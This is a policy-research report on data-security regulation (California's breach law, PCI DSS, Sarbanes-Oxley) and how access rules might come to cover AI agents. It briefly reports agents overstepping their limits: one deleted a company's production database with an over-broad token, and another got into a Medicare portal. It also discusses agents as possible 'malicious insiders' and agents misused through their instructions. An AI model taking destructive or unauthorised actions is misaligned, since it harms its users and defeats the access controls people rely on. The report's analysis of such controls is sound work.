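The two causal checks in the sample question are hard to apply to this case. Winn (2009), citing an Assembly committee hearing on the bill, writes in *Are "Better" Security Breach Notification Laws Possible?* that legislators enacted SB 1386 in response to the Teale breach. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) never mention Teale and instead refer to the growth of identity theft, including a 108% rise in cases reported to the Los Angeles County sheriff. Only the history of AB 2297 shows that the rule was partly anticipatory and partly reactive, since the statute alone would suggest it was anticipatory and the committee record would suggest it was reactive.

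The known harm was small, too. Senate testimony mentioned an attempt from Germany to get into one worker's bank accounts and an attempt to change the address on another's credit card. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Identity Theft Precautions for California State Employees* (June 2002) cited news reports that officials were fairly sure nobody had removed any data. The Swiss floods that changed policy were the most expensive ones, but in California, who the victims were seems to have mattered more. An agent that exposed a parliament's own personnel files might be more likely to prompt an access rule than one that cost a private company far more money.

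### Why legislators started with disclosure

SB 1386 mainly requires anyone who holds computerised personal information about Californians to tell them if an unauthorised person acquires it. Legislators did not have to decide what a good password is or who should have access to a payroll database. Regan (2009), in *Federal Security Breach Notifications*, adds that organisations moved data in ways ranging from encrypted high-speed links to unencrypted discs sent by courier, so a rule about any one technology would have missed much of the problem. A notification law let each organisation choose its own security and imposed a burden only if that security failed.

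Lawmakers also had models to copy. Regan traces the use of notices to privacy principles that a federal advisory committee set out in 1973, and Winn compares the law to environmental statutes that make companies disclose their pollution. Even Mulligan's last-minute suggestion was in this sense the kind of ready-made proposal Kingdon describes.

Mandatory disclosure was not easy to pass at first. The Investment Company Institute (2002), which represents mutual funds, strongly opposed it in a letter to Peace on 14 June. It calculated that one Californian member with 15 million shareholders would spend about $5 million on postage after a single breach. It also warned that notices would give hackers the publicity they wanted, and that a company could escape the duty to notify by never checking for break-ins.

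The final text met some of these objections. The June draft covered personal information that an unauthorised person "may have" accessed, whereas the enacted law covers unencrypted information that such a person has acquired or probably acquired. An organisation that would have to spend more than $250,000 on notices, or notify more than 500,000 people, may use email, its website and statewide media instead. Simitian recalls that opposition had almost disappeared by the end. It was hard to argue in public that people shouldn't know who has their Social Security number, especially to legislators who had just waited weeks for their own notification letters.

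Disclosure can also help legislators learn how big the problem is. California's first law did little to help with this because it required companies to notify victims but not the state. Journalists and non-profit groups counted the breaches until 2012, when California began requiring companies to send the attorney general sample notices from larger breaches.

### From one state to fifty

No other state copied California in 2003 or 2004. In February 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that traded in personal data, disclosed that it had sold the details of about 145,000 people to criminals posing as business owners. Regan notes that California's law, SB 1386, required ChoicePoint to tell the affected Californians, and that the company told people in other states after the story got out. Without the law, the public might never have heard of the sale. SB 1386 therefore helped create the focusing event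 that spread notification laws to the rest of the country. LexisNexis, Bank of America and Citibank disclosed breaches soon afterwards, and by the end of October the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse had listed 80 breaches in eight months, affecting more than 50 million people.

| Year of enactment | States that passed a law | Share of the states still without one |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1 | 2% |
| 2003–2004 | 0 | 0% |
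| 2005 | 21 | 43% |
| 2006 | 12 | 43% |
| 2007 | 4 | 25% |
| 2008 | 6 | 50% |
| 2009–2010 | 2 | 33% |
| 2011–2018 | 4 | 100% |

Other counts differ by one or two in some years because a few early laws covered only state agencies or data brokers. The total of 44 by the end of 2008 matches Regan's figure for June 2009. South Dakota and Alabama were the last states to pass notification laws, both in March 2018.

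The last column is a crude hazard rate. After ChoicePoint, it rose from zero to 43% a year and stayed at 25% or more through 2008, much longer than Downs's cycle of alarm and boredom would suggest. New breaches kept coming to light, partly because each new law exposed more of them. The pattern also matters for any forecast that covers many governments. If each of twenty governments independently had a 5% chance of adopting a rule in a given year, the chance that at least one would adopt it would be 64%. But governments copy each other, so their decisions wouldn't be independent.

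Congress failed to pass a notification law, although it was responding to the same breaches as the states and could also have copied California's law. Members introduced almost twenty bills in 2005 and 2006. Eight committees had jurisdiction, and in 2006 two House committees each replaced the text of the other's bill with their own. The hardest question was whether a federal law should override the state ones. Businesses wanted a uniform rule, while Simitian told a security conference that California's law had already become "a de facto national standard" and that Congress should not weaken it, as Route Fifty's *Don't undo progress, California legislator asks* (2007) reports.

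Congress did pass narrower laws, one after a 2006 breach at the Department of Veterans Affairs that compromised data on 26.5 million veterans, and another covering health records in 2009. But it had still not passed a general notification law when California amended its own in October 2025. Since 1 January 2026, organisations there have had 30 days to notify people, with two exceptions (Pillsbury, 2025). For the 23 years before the amendment, the law had set no fixed deadline and required only notice "without unreasonable delay", which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection judged insufficient in *SB 446* (2025).

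### From notice to access control in Massachusetts

California went beyond notification in 2004 with a law requiring businesses to use "reasonable security procedures and practices", but Winn points out that it gave no guidance on what was reasonable. About half the states eventually adopted similar laws, which, like California's, impose general duties rather than access rules.

Massachusetts went beyond notification and also regulated data security. In January 2007 TJX, the Massachusetts company that owns T.J. Maxx and Marshalls, revealed that hackers had taken customers' card data. Later estimates put the number of cards at more than 45 million. In August 2007 the state passed a notification law, as most other states had already done. The same act required the state's consumer affairs office to write security regulations, which it issued as 201 CMR 17.00 in September 2008.

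The regulation applies to anyone who holds certain personal information about a Massachusetts resident. As far as technically feasible, they must restrict access to computer records to "those who need such information to perform their job duties". They must also give each user a unique identity and password, and encrypt personal data on laptops. The first requirement makes least privilege a legal duty for businesses of every kind. If it said "assigned task" instead of "job duties", it would come close to meeting condition 5 of the sample question.

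| Stage | California notification law | Massachusetts access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Breach becomes public | May 2002 | January 2007 |
| Adoption | September 2002 (4 months) | September 2008 (20 months) |
| Compliance due | July 2003 (13 months) | March 2010 (37 months) |

The office had first set the compliance date for January 2009, then postponed it three times and gave small businesses more flexibility. The country took six years to get from California's first law, a general reporting rule, to a rule like this, and few states have copied it. Several instead passed laws imposing payment card security duties.

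It's also unclear how much of the access requirement is due to TJX. The intruders got in through a shop's badly protected wireless network, and the regulation's closest match to that failure is its requirement to encrypt personal data sent wirelessly. Limiting staff to the records they need was standard security advice long before 2007. TJX helps explain why Massachusetts acted when it did, but the drafters would probably have included the access clause after almost any large breach.

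### Did notification reduce the harm?

The best-known study is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti. They used identity theft complaints that consumers in each state made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in a state after its law with the change over the same period in states that had none. In simplified form, the model is

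$$y_{st} = \alpha_s + \gamma_t + \beta L_{st} + \varepsilon_{st}$$

where $y_{st}$ is reported identity theft in state $s$ at time $t$, and $L_{st}$ is 1 if the state has a law in force and 0 if not. The term $\alpha_s$ absorbs lasting differences between states, $\gamma_t$ absorbs changes that affect the whole country, and $\varepsilon_{st}$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. That leaves $\beta$ as the estimated effect of a law. It came out as a fall of about 6.1% in identity theft caused by data breaches.

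The effect is modest and not well established. A 2008 draft by the same team, which Winn cites, found almost no discernible effect. Complaints are an imperfect measure because many victims never report the crime, and people who have just received a breach notice may be more likely to notice and report it. If companies were already notifying customers nationwide because of California's law, states without their own law also had some of its benefits, which would make the estimate too small.

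Later studies haven't found a larger effect. *More Than a Suspect* (2020), by Fabio Bisogni and Hadi Asghari, used data from 2005 to 2017 and found that notification laws slightly reduced identity theft. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, by Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler, found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. But breach counts are a flawed measure, because a law that forces companies to report breaches will raise the count even if security improves. Similarly, a jump in recorded agent incidents after a reporting rule takes effect would be weak evidence that agents had become more dangerous.

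Winn argues that notification laws will probably have weak effects because nobody audits companies to see whether they report breaches, so a business that keeps quiet runs little risk. The mutual funds made a similar argument to Peace in 2002, though they opposed having a law and Winn wants a stronger one.

### Will rules on agents arrive in the same order?

Laws covering American businesses in general first required them to disclose breaches, then to meet a vague duty of security, and last, in only a few places, to adopt specific access controls. A forecaster who applied that order to AI agents would expect several reporting rules before the first access rule, with some years between them.

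In health care, mandatory access controls came before breach notification. The HIPAA Security Rule prescribed access controls in 2003, but hospitals had no federal duty to notify patients of breaches until the HITECH Act of 2009. The order was probably different because Congress had already told the federal health department to set standards for one industry, so the department could go into detail, while state legislators were writing for every business and chose something short. By this reasoning, a new AI statute is likely to begin with reporting, but a health or banking regulator could limit what agents may access without waiting for a statute.

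Disclosure may also be less useful for agent incidents than it was for stolen data. The people in the Teale database could not protect themselves until somebody told them about the breach, but PocketOS did not need to be notified that its production database was gone. The Medicare breach is more like Teale, since OpenAI disclosed it months after the agent got in, so the argument for notification still applies to agents that enter other people's systems. It is weaker for agents that destroy their own users' data, and legislators may respond to those incidents by limiting permissions without first requiring notification.

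Access rules are also easier to draft now. A legislator in 2026 can adapt the Massachusetts wording or the HIPAA rule, and Australia is already planning a reporting duty and security requirements in one package. But the two parts of a combined law might not take effect together. Massachusetts put notification and security regulations in a single act, yet businesses had to report breaches from October 2007, more than two years before they had to restrict access.

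## Case study: the payment card security standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of twelve security requirements for organisations that handle card data. Private companies wrote it and enforce it worldwide through contracts. When Massachusetts began requiring businesses to limit access to personal data in March 2010, those that took payment cards already had a similar duty under the standard. The standard is probably the best precedent for an access rule that no legislature has to pass, and since March 2025 it has included limits on software accounts, which apply to some AI agents.

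### How a contract becomes compulsory

A shop that takes cards usually has a contract with a bank, called an *acquirer*, rather than with Visa. The acquirer collects the shop's card payments and has its own contract with Visa. Savage reports in *How Visa made a safer internet* that Visa holds its member banks responsible for whether merchants comply, and treats penalties as a confidential matter between itself and the bank. The bank therefore has good reason to put the security rules in its contract with the shop and to pass on any fine. Payment processors, which carry transactions between shops and networks, are in a similar position because they need a member bank to sponsor them before they can use the Visa or MasterCard network (Perry 2005, *Statement of John M. Perry*).

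When Visa announced its first internet security rules, the possible sanctions were fines, a cap on a merchant's card sales and expulsion from the network, according to Reuters' *Visa Sets Net Security Measures* (2000). SC Magazine's *Retailers rush to meet creditcard deadlines* gives the initial fine a few years later as $50,000, but expulsion would usually be far worse. Michael Jones, chief information officer of the craft chain Michaels, told Congress in 2009 that a retailer like Michaels could not survive without taking Visa. No law requires a shop to accept cards, but losing the ability to accept them is the kind of market exclusion that counts as binding in the sample question.

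### A rule without a famous breach

Visa announced those rules in August 2000. There were ten, including firewalls, encryption and a unique ID for each person with access to card data. Pinsent Masons' *Visa sets new rules for ISPs and merchants* gives the deadlines as the end of 2000 for internet providers that supported Visa transactions and the end of 2001 for online merchants. The rules grew into Visa's Cardholder Information Security Program. Other networks had their own programmes, and in December 2004 six of them adopted a single standard based on Visa's, with compliance due by 30 June 2005.

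The best-known early breach became public on 17 June 2005, thirteen days before that deadline. MasterCard announced that an intruder had broken into CardSystems Solutions, a processor with about 115 employees that served more than 110,000 businesses. The breach may have exposed more than 40 million card accounts. Perry, who ran the company, testified that the intruder had planted a program on its systems in September 2004, and that investigators could confirm the theft of 239,000 account numbers. CardSystems had kept card data in readable form, which broke the networks' rules.

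So the joint standard was not a response to CardSystems, although the intruder was already in the company's systems when the networks adopted it. The evidence that it was a response to accumulating fraud is stronger but still mixed. Visa told Reuters in 2000 that the rate of online fraud was more than three times that of card fraud overall. But its overall US fraud losses had just fallen to a record low of six cents per $100, and online purchases were only about 2% of its US card volume, though it expected that share to reach 10% by 2003. Visa also said it wanted to head off government regulation.

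One notorious theft, of about 300,000 card numbers from the online music shop CD Universe, became public in January 2000, but Visa had approved its programme in 1999. The rules would probably fail both causal checks in the sample question, since Visa cited fraud in general and had a plan before the theft. They were mostly anticipatory, though partly a response to real losses.

CardSystems mattered more for enforcement. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Credit Card Data Processing* (2006) records a July 2005 hearing, held just after Visa and American Express said they would stop using the company. MasterCard gave CardSystems until the end of August to comply. Perry told the committee that the company faced "imminent extinction", and that other companies would now have less incentive to report a breach. Pay By Touch, another payments company, bought its assets that December. One security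 executive told Savage that most merchants hadn't understood that the standard "had teeth". Even so, only 12% of Visa's largest merchants were compliant in March 2006, according to iTnews' *PCI DSS, five years on*.

In September 2006, five card networks founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard. The council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006) gives consistency and lower costs as reasons and mentions no particular breach. The council writes the requirements but cannot fine anyone, because each network still runs its own compliance programme.

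The council has made at least one clearly reactive change. In October 2014, researchers at Google disclosed a serious flaw in SSL, an old method of encrypting web traffic. Six months later, the council released version 3.1 of the standard, which required companies to stop relying on SSL. The council first set a deadline of June 2016, then postponed it by two years.

| Rule | Announced or adopted | Compliance due | Gap |
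|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's rules for online merchants | August 2000 | End of 2001 | 17 months |
| First joint standard | December 2004 | June 2005 | 6 months |
| End of reliance on SSL | April 2015 | June 2018, after postponement | 38 months |
| Version 4 rules on software accounts | March 2022 | March 2025 | 36 months |

The six-month gap is misleadingly short, because many merchants already had to meet Visa's version of the same rules. For new obligations, private rules have not reliably taken effect faster than state regulation. Visa gave internet providers less than five months, but it gave online merchants almost as long as the 18 months Massachusetts allowed between its final regulation and compliance. The two later changes to the standard took about twice as long as the Massachusetts regulation.

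### What Requirements 7 and 8 demand

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) is version 4.0.1, a light revision of version 4.0, which appeared in March 2022. Under Requirement 7, only people with a business need may access card data and the systems around it. A company must grant each user the least privilege the job requires, get an authorised person to approve it, and review user accounts every six months. Its access control system must refuse all access by default.

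Requirement 8 covers how users prove their identity. Each user needs a unique ID. A user who logs in with only a password must change it every 90 days, unless the company continuously analyses the account's security and adjusts access in real time. Access to the part of the network that holds card data requires *multi-factor authentication*, meaning at least two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a phone.

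The council wrote these rules mainly for human users, but version 4 added others for *application and system accounts*, which software uses to log in to other software. The additions were among 51 new controls that the council introduced in 2022 and made compulsory after 31 March 2025, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *PCI DSS Future-Dated Controls*. Requirement 7.2.5, reproduced in WithPCI's *7.2.5 All application and system accounts and related access privileges are assigned*, limits each account to the least privileges necessary for the system to operate, and to the systems that need the account. Management has to review that access at intervals the company sets through its own risk analysis.

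Requirement 8.6 deals with a common abuse, in which a person logs in through a software account without leaving a trace of who they were. A company must prevent such logins except in unusual circumstances, when a manager must approve the login and every action must be attributable to an individual (WithPCI, *8.6.1 If accounts used by systems or applications can be used for*). Programmers may not write the passwords for these accounts into scripts or configuration files.

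### An agent with access to card data

Suppose a hotel chain uses an agent to answer guests who dispute a charge. The agent needs to look up one booking at a time and see the last four digits of the card. Under Requirement 7.2.5, its account should allow only that, and not exporting the whole guest table or opening the payroll system. A manager would also have to confirm periodically that this access was still appropriate. These requirements are close to the access rule in the sample question.

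The standard fits AI agents less well in other places. Multi-factor authentication does not apply to software accounts that perform automated functions, so the agent could gain access with a single credential. The standard defines an interactive login as one by a person, so Requirement 8.6 might not cover an agent that clicks through a website as an employee would, unless an employee was directing it. And "necessary for the system to operate" is a loose test for a general-purpose agent. If the hotel also asks it to issue refunds and update bookings, its account could hold all three sets of permissions at all times, even though each task needs only one set.

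An employee might also let an agent use their login. The agent would then have all the access the employee's job requires, which is usually much more than the task requires, and the logs would record the agent's actions under the employee's name.

If the deleted volume had held card data, Requirement 7.2.5 would have ruled out the PocketOS token, which was meant for changing domain settings but could also delete the volume. The ban on passwords in files would probably not have helped, since it covers passwords for accounts that people can log in to, and this was a token for sending commands. None of the ordinary tokens that Railway listed was narrow enough to comply with Requirement 7.2.5. The standard leaves a company responsible for card data it hands to an outside provider, so PocketOS would have had to find another safeguard or another host. A rule that binds only a platform's users can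 therefore put pressure on the platform too.

### What the council and the networks have said about agents

Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, complains that the standard does not mention agents that read messages and query databases. That is correct, but the standard's general rules still apply to them. The council's first AI guidance, issued in March 2025, covered how assessors may use AI in their own work.

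The PCI Security Standards Council's later *AI Principles* are much more relevant. They advise companies to give an AI system its own credentials, limited to its use and easy to revoke, and to keep it away from systems it doesn't need. A named human should be responsible for what the AI system does, and the system should not give management approvals. Companies should also plan for the possibility that an agent becomes a "malicious insider". Nearly all of this is guidance. The one "must" is that AI systems meet the PCI requirements that already apply. This makes Requirement 7.2.5 binding on agents that handle card data but adds no new duty.

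For agents that make purchases, the principles suggest single-use card numbers or *payment tokens*, which stand in for the real number and can carry a spending limit. The council notes that its requirements don't cover such limits. In April 2025 Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce, both of which give an agent a token in place of the card number and let the cardholder restrict what it buys. In October 2025 Visa added a protocol that lets an approved agent identify itself to merchants. The card network can refuse a payment that breaks a token's limits, so the control doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. But at launch these programmes bound only the companies that joined them, so an agent with an ordinary card number could still type it into a checkout page.

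### Three states that borrowed the standard

Minnesota acted first, in May 2007, four months after TJX disclosed its breach. Its law bans businesses from keeping certain card data, such as the full contents of the magnetic stripe, after a transaction is approved, and makes violators reimburse banks for the cost of a breach. Washington's 2010 law also makes large businesses and processors pay banks' costs if they fail to take reasonable care, but protects those that an assessor has recently certified. Both laws mainly assign liability, and neither legally requires businesses to follow Requirement 7.

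Nevada's 2009 law requires businesses that accept payment cards there to comply with the *current* version of PCI DSS, by the dates in the standard itself. The standard's requirements on software accounts therefore became part of Nevada law in 2025 without a vote in the legislature. If the PCI council ever wrote a requirement that named AI agents, it would become Nevada law in the same way.

### Certified companies that were breached

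On 27 February 2008 the supermarket chain Hannaford Brothers learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. The next day it received its certificate of compliance. Representative Yvette Clarke described the episode at a March 2009 hearing, printed as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010), and concluded that compliance was not enough to keep a company secure. CardSystems also had a certificate. A Visa-approved assessor had passed it in late 2003, although a later investigation found that it had been storing forbidden data since 1998.

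Robert Russo, who ran the council, replied that no breached company had ever been found fully compliant at the time of its breach. A company can pass an assessment and fall out of compliance the next day by delaying a software update. Visa gave a similar account of its own investigations.

This defence is hard to test. Jones counted more than 220 sub-requirements, and investigators who check them all after a breach will probably find one that the company missed. A fair test would also check companies that were not breached, and many of those would fail too. Verizon, whose staff assess companies against the standard, found that only 27.9% of the organisations it checked in 2019 had stayed fully compliant between annual assessments, down from 55.4% in 2016. Visa told the 2009 hearing that about 90% of large American merchants had validated their compliance. Both figures can be right, because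 passing an annual assessment is much easier than complying all year.

Fraud rates don't show whether the standard works. Visa's US fraud losses had already fallen from 18 cents per $100 in 1992 to six cents before its rules took effect, and were five cents in July 2005. Jones thought card data was safer than before the standard, but probably would have become safer without it.

He also complained that the card companies wrote the rules to suit themselves. Michaels encrypted card numbers on its own network, but had to decrypt them before sending them for approval because the banks would not accept encrypted transactions. Michaels had been asking for a change for three years. A company that writes rules for other people's agents would also be tempted to leave its own systems unchanged.

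### Who could do the same for agents

Card networks could act only on agents that pay for things or can affect the security of card data, so their rules would not cover the portal in the Medicare breach. Within payments, though, they have contracts, assessors and the council's principles, which could serve as a draft. The SSL case suggests that the council could publish a short revision about six months after a shock, with compliance one to three years later. An agent that leaked millions of card numbers would be a likely trigger. If the problem was unauthorised purchases, the networks might prefer to change who pays for the losses. They did this in 2015 to push American shops towards chip cards, making shops without chip readers liable for some counterfeit fraud.

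Cyber insurers reach a wider range of businesses. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021, many of them refused to cover companies without multi-factor authentication. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a customer's policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. Most policies last a year, so an insurer could add a condition on agent permissions to nearly all its policies within a year. But it would mostly check customers' answers after a claim, and a business can choose to go without cover. Insurers can also stop covering the risk, which may make a company more careful but doesn't require it to adopt access controls. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

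Cloud and app platforms have the strongest means of enforcement because they run the check themselves. A hosting company can stop issuing unlimited tokens, and an app store can reject an agent that asks for more access than it needs. They can also move quickly. Microsoft began requiring multi-factor authentication for Azure administrators in October 2024, about five months after announcing it, and Railway began delaying deletions within days of the PocketOS incident. The platforms' main constraint is that customers who find the limits annoying can go elsewhere.

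The sample question requires a mandate from a government or an industry body, so a single platform's terms would not count. A joint standard from several cloud companies could count if they enforced it through their contracts. The card networks took more than four years to move from Visa's own rules to a joint standard.

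## Case study: accounting fraud and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the American law that followed accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, is a major reason listed companies in the United States check who can log in to their accounting systems and what each user can do there. Unlike the payment card standard, it contains almost no explicit limits on access. Congress passed it about nine months after the first scandal began, and the audited checks took about three years to arrive.

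### The second scandal

On 16 October 2001, the energy company Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. It had used partnerships, some run by its own finance chief, to keep debts out of its accounts. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. By February 2002, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*, thirteen congressional committees and subcommittees were investigating.

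On 24 April, the House of Representatives passed a fairly modest bill by Michael Oxley, a Republican, by 334 votes to 90. Paul Sarbanes, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wanted a tougher law and had much more trouble advancing it. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) describes how Republicans on the committee filed more than a hundred amendments. In early June, the Senate majority leader hoped at best for a vote after the August recess, and opponents of the bill thought interest in Enron had already faded.

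Sarbanes won over Michael Enzi, the only accountant in the Senate, by letting up to two accountants sit on the board that would oversee auditors. The committee approved the bill 17–4 on 18 June, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002). The vote came a week before the WorldCom news, although CNN (2002) later reported that the bill had seemed unlikely to leave committee until that news broke.

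On 25 June the telecoms company WorldCom disclosed that it had booked more than $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments, which inflated its profits. The Senate moved its vote up to July and passed the bill 97–0 on 15 July. On 25 July the House approved the final text 423–3 and the Senate 99–0, according to Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 854* (2002) and *107th Congress > Senate > Vote 572* (2002). President Bush signed it on 30 July.

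The WorldCom scandal brought the vote forward by at least several weeks and ended open opposition in the Senate. It probably affected the law's content too. The SEC Historical Society thinks that if the scandals had stopped at Enron, Oxley's weaker bill would likely have been the basis for reform. But the stock market was falling during the same weeks, so it's hard to separate its effect from WorldCom's. Section 404 on internal controls, the part of the law that matters most here, was already in the committee's bill before the scandal broke.

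Hardly anyone seems to have paid attention to section 404. Romano counted the issues that 53 senators raised in the July debate. Twenty-three spoke about criminal penalties and 21 about limits on the consulting work that auditors could sell to their clients. Internal controls, the subject of section 404, are not on Romano's list. Yet John and Marano (2007), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, attribute most of the law's burden on small and mid-sized companies to that section, which is only 168 words long.

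### From 168 words to a list of user accounts

Two sections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 started the move toward mandatory access controls. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report, and to state that they have evaluated the company's *internal controls*, the procedures that keep its accounts reliable. Section 404 requires management to publish an assessment of those controls every year, and the company's outside auditor to give an opinion on that assessment. Neither section mentions passwords, user accounts or permissions.

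The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, then had to define internal control. *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003) defines it to include preventing or detecting in time any "unauthorized acquisition, use or disposition" of company assets that could have a material effect on the accounts. The SEC added this clause because companies might otherwise have disagreed about whether protecting assets counted as internal control.

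Requirements for internal controls, including limits on access, predated Sarbanes-Oxley. Since 1977 federal law had required listed companies to allow access to assets only as management authorised. Congress passed that law after the Watergate investigations turned up secret corporate payments. By 1988 the accounting profession's own standards gave authorised access to "computer programs and data files" as an example of a control. Since 1993 large banks had published audited assessments much like those section 404 later required. A member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the 2002 Act created, said in 2005 that auditors kept telling him they had done this sort of work twenty years earlier. For most companies, Sarbanes-Oxley added the requirements that an executive sign off on the controls and an outside auditor examine them.

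The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2* required auditors to test controls directly, not merely review management's paperwork. In explaining the standard, the board described some IT controls as pervasive, meaning that other controls depend on them. For example, if any employee can edit the ledger, a manager's signature on the original invoice proves very little. A guide from the IT Governance Institute groups these controls into program development, program changes, computer operations, and access to programs and data.

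| Step | Date | Months since Enron's October announcement |
|---|---|---|
| House passes Oxley's bill | 24 April 2002 | 6 |
| WorldCom discloses its false accounts | 25 June 2002 | 8 |
| Bush signs the Act | 30 July 2002 | 9 |
| Section 302 certifications begin | 29 August 2002 | 10 |
| SEC votes for its section 404 rule | 27 May 2003 | 19 |
| PCAOB adopts its audit standard | 9 March 2004 | 29 |
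| First financial years covered, larger companies | ending from 15 November 2004 | 37 |

The SEC first set June 2004 as the starting point for larger companies, then postponed it by five months. The total of 37 months is the same as for the Massachusetts data security regulation, although Massachusetts took more than twice as long to adopt its rule. Congress saved time by leaving the details to the SEC and the board, which then spent most of that time working them out.

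Section 404 was also unusual in that its sanction for weak controls is disclosure, and the section itself sets no fine. Under the standard, which the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004) prints in full, controls are effective only if there is no *material weakness*, roughly a flaw that could let a significant error into the published accounts. A company with a material weakness has to say so in its annual report, and so does its auditor. Companies have to report on their controls every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and executives would much rather correct a list of system users than explain its problems to shareholders.

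An auditor asks for a list of everyone who can post entries to the ledger and compares it with the current staff. The auditor then checks who approved a sample of new accounts and how quickly a sample of former employees lost access. Separation of duties means that no single person should be able to add a supplier, enter its invoice and approve the payment. The auditor also looks for evidence that someone other than the programmer tested and approved each program change.

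These tests would have done little to stop the frauds that led to them. The WorldCom staff who made the false entries were authorized to use the ledger, and their superiors had told them what to enter. Enron's partnerships did not involve access to its computer systems. An incident can therefore lead to access controls even if weak access control didn't cause it, provided the resulting law is broad and the people who write the detailed rules already think access matters.

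### An agent that can post to the ledger

Suppose a listed manufacturer has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders and posts about 40,000 ledger entries a month. The agent's account would appear on the auditor's list like any other. The auditor would ask who approved it, whether it can post to parts of the ledger unrelated to suppliers, and when somebody last reviewed it.

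That list is no longer enough, however. Anyone who can give the agent instructions may be able to post entries through it. A sales clerk with no ledger account of their own might ask the agent to "correct" an invoice, and the log would show only the agent's name. The auditor would have to ask for a second list, of the people and programs that can instruct the agent, and check that the agent refuses requests beyond what the requester could do directly. (A refusal that depends on the agent's own judgement is weak evidence. A check in the accounting software is better.)

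Separation of duties is harder. The agent shouldn't approve its own entries, so the company might give that job to another agent with its own account. The duties would then look separate on a chart of permissions, but if both agents run on the same model and read the same misleading invoice, they may well make the same mistake. One administrator may also control both agents. A cautious auditor would probably want a person, or a fixed rule in the payment system, to approve anything above a certain amount.

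An ordinary accounting program does the same thing until somebody alters it, but an agent's behaviour can change when the company edits its instructions, connects a new tool or moves to a newer model. Each of these is a program change that needs testing and approval. If the supplier can update the model without notice, the company will struggle to show that the agent it tested in March was the one posting entries in November.

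Auditors can often rely on very few tests of a fully automated control, because a program that handles one invoice correctly should handle the next identical one the same way. An AI agent may not, so the auditor would need to test a sample, as with human work. Suppose the auditor checks 25 entries at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $r$, the chance of that result is $(1-r)^{25}$, which falls to 10% when $r$ is about 8.8%. The auditor can therefore be 90% confident only that fewer than about 8.8% of entries are wrong. If the agent posts 40,000 entries a month, that could still mean up to about 3,500 wrong entries. A larger sample would help, but it would be simpler to stop the agent from posting any entry above a set value without approval.

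So listed companies already have a reason to limit the permissions of agents that work with their accounts, even without a new law. But Section 404 does not apply to private companies, and it covers only risks to the financial statements. An agent that deletes a customer database or reads patients' files may not affect those statements materially.

If Congress required companies to assess their controls over AI agents and have someone independent check them, the statute would fail condition 5 of the sample question, since a duty to assess risk is not an access rule. Companies might still limit agents' permissions because of the statute, as they limited their accounting staff's permissions under Sarbanes-Oxley. The question could then resolve No even though companies were adopting the restrictions it is meant to measure.

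### Loosening

Companies complained about the cost before the audit standard was final. The PCAOB received 189 letters on its draft. Nearly all the investors and auditors who wrote supported the audit's broad scope, while many companies called it excessive. The auditors had a financial interest, since they would be paid for the work. The board kept the scope but let auditors rely more on checks by a company's own staff.

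The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) replaced the earlier standard for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007. It let auditors concentrate on the accounts most likely to be wrong and no longer required them to give a separate opinion on management's assessment, but the audit still covered user access and program changes.

The SEC originally told small companies to start with financial years ending from April 2005, but the deadline was postponed several times. In May 2007 the SEC approved relaxed guidance for smaller companies, mostly those with less than $75 million of publicly held shares. The Congressional Research Service (2007) describes this guidance and a proposal to delay the companies' audits by another year. Their managers began publishing assessments for years ending from 15 December 2007, more than six years after Enron's announcement. The auditor's part was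 delayed several more times and never took effect for them, because Congress permanently exempted them from it in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. A 2012 act then exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC excused more companies with low revenue.

Efforts to weaken the act have continued. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the provision was removed in the Senate. On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from the audit of their internal controls. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026) explains that only companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares for two years running would still need the audit. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* gives the SEC's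 estimate that 26.7% of companies would be newly exempt, bringing the total without such an audit to about 81%. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October.

The largest companies would remain fully subject to section 404. They make up 19.2% of companies filing on domestic forms and account for 93.5% of the value of publicly held shares, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* notes that management's own assessment would stay compulsory for every company.

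In 2010 Congress defined the exemption by reference to categories in the SEC's rules, and the SEC now proposes to redraw those categories. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, doubts that it has the authority to do so. If the drafters of an access rule for agents want its size threshold to stay fixed, they might put it in the statute.

### Costs and benefits

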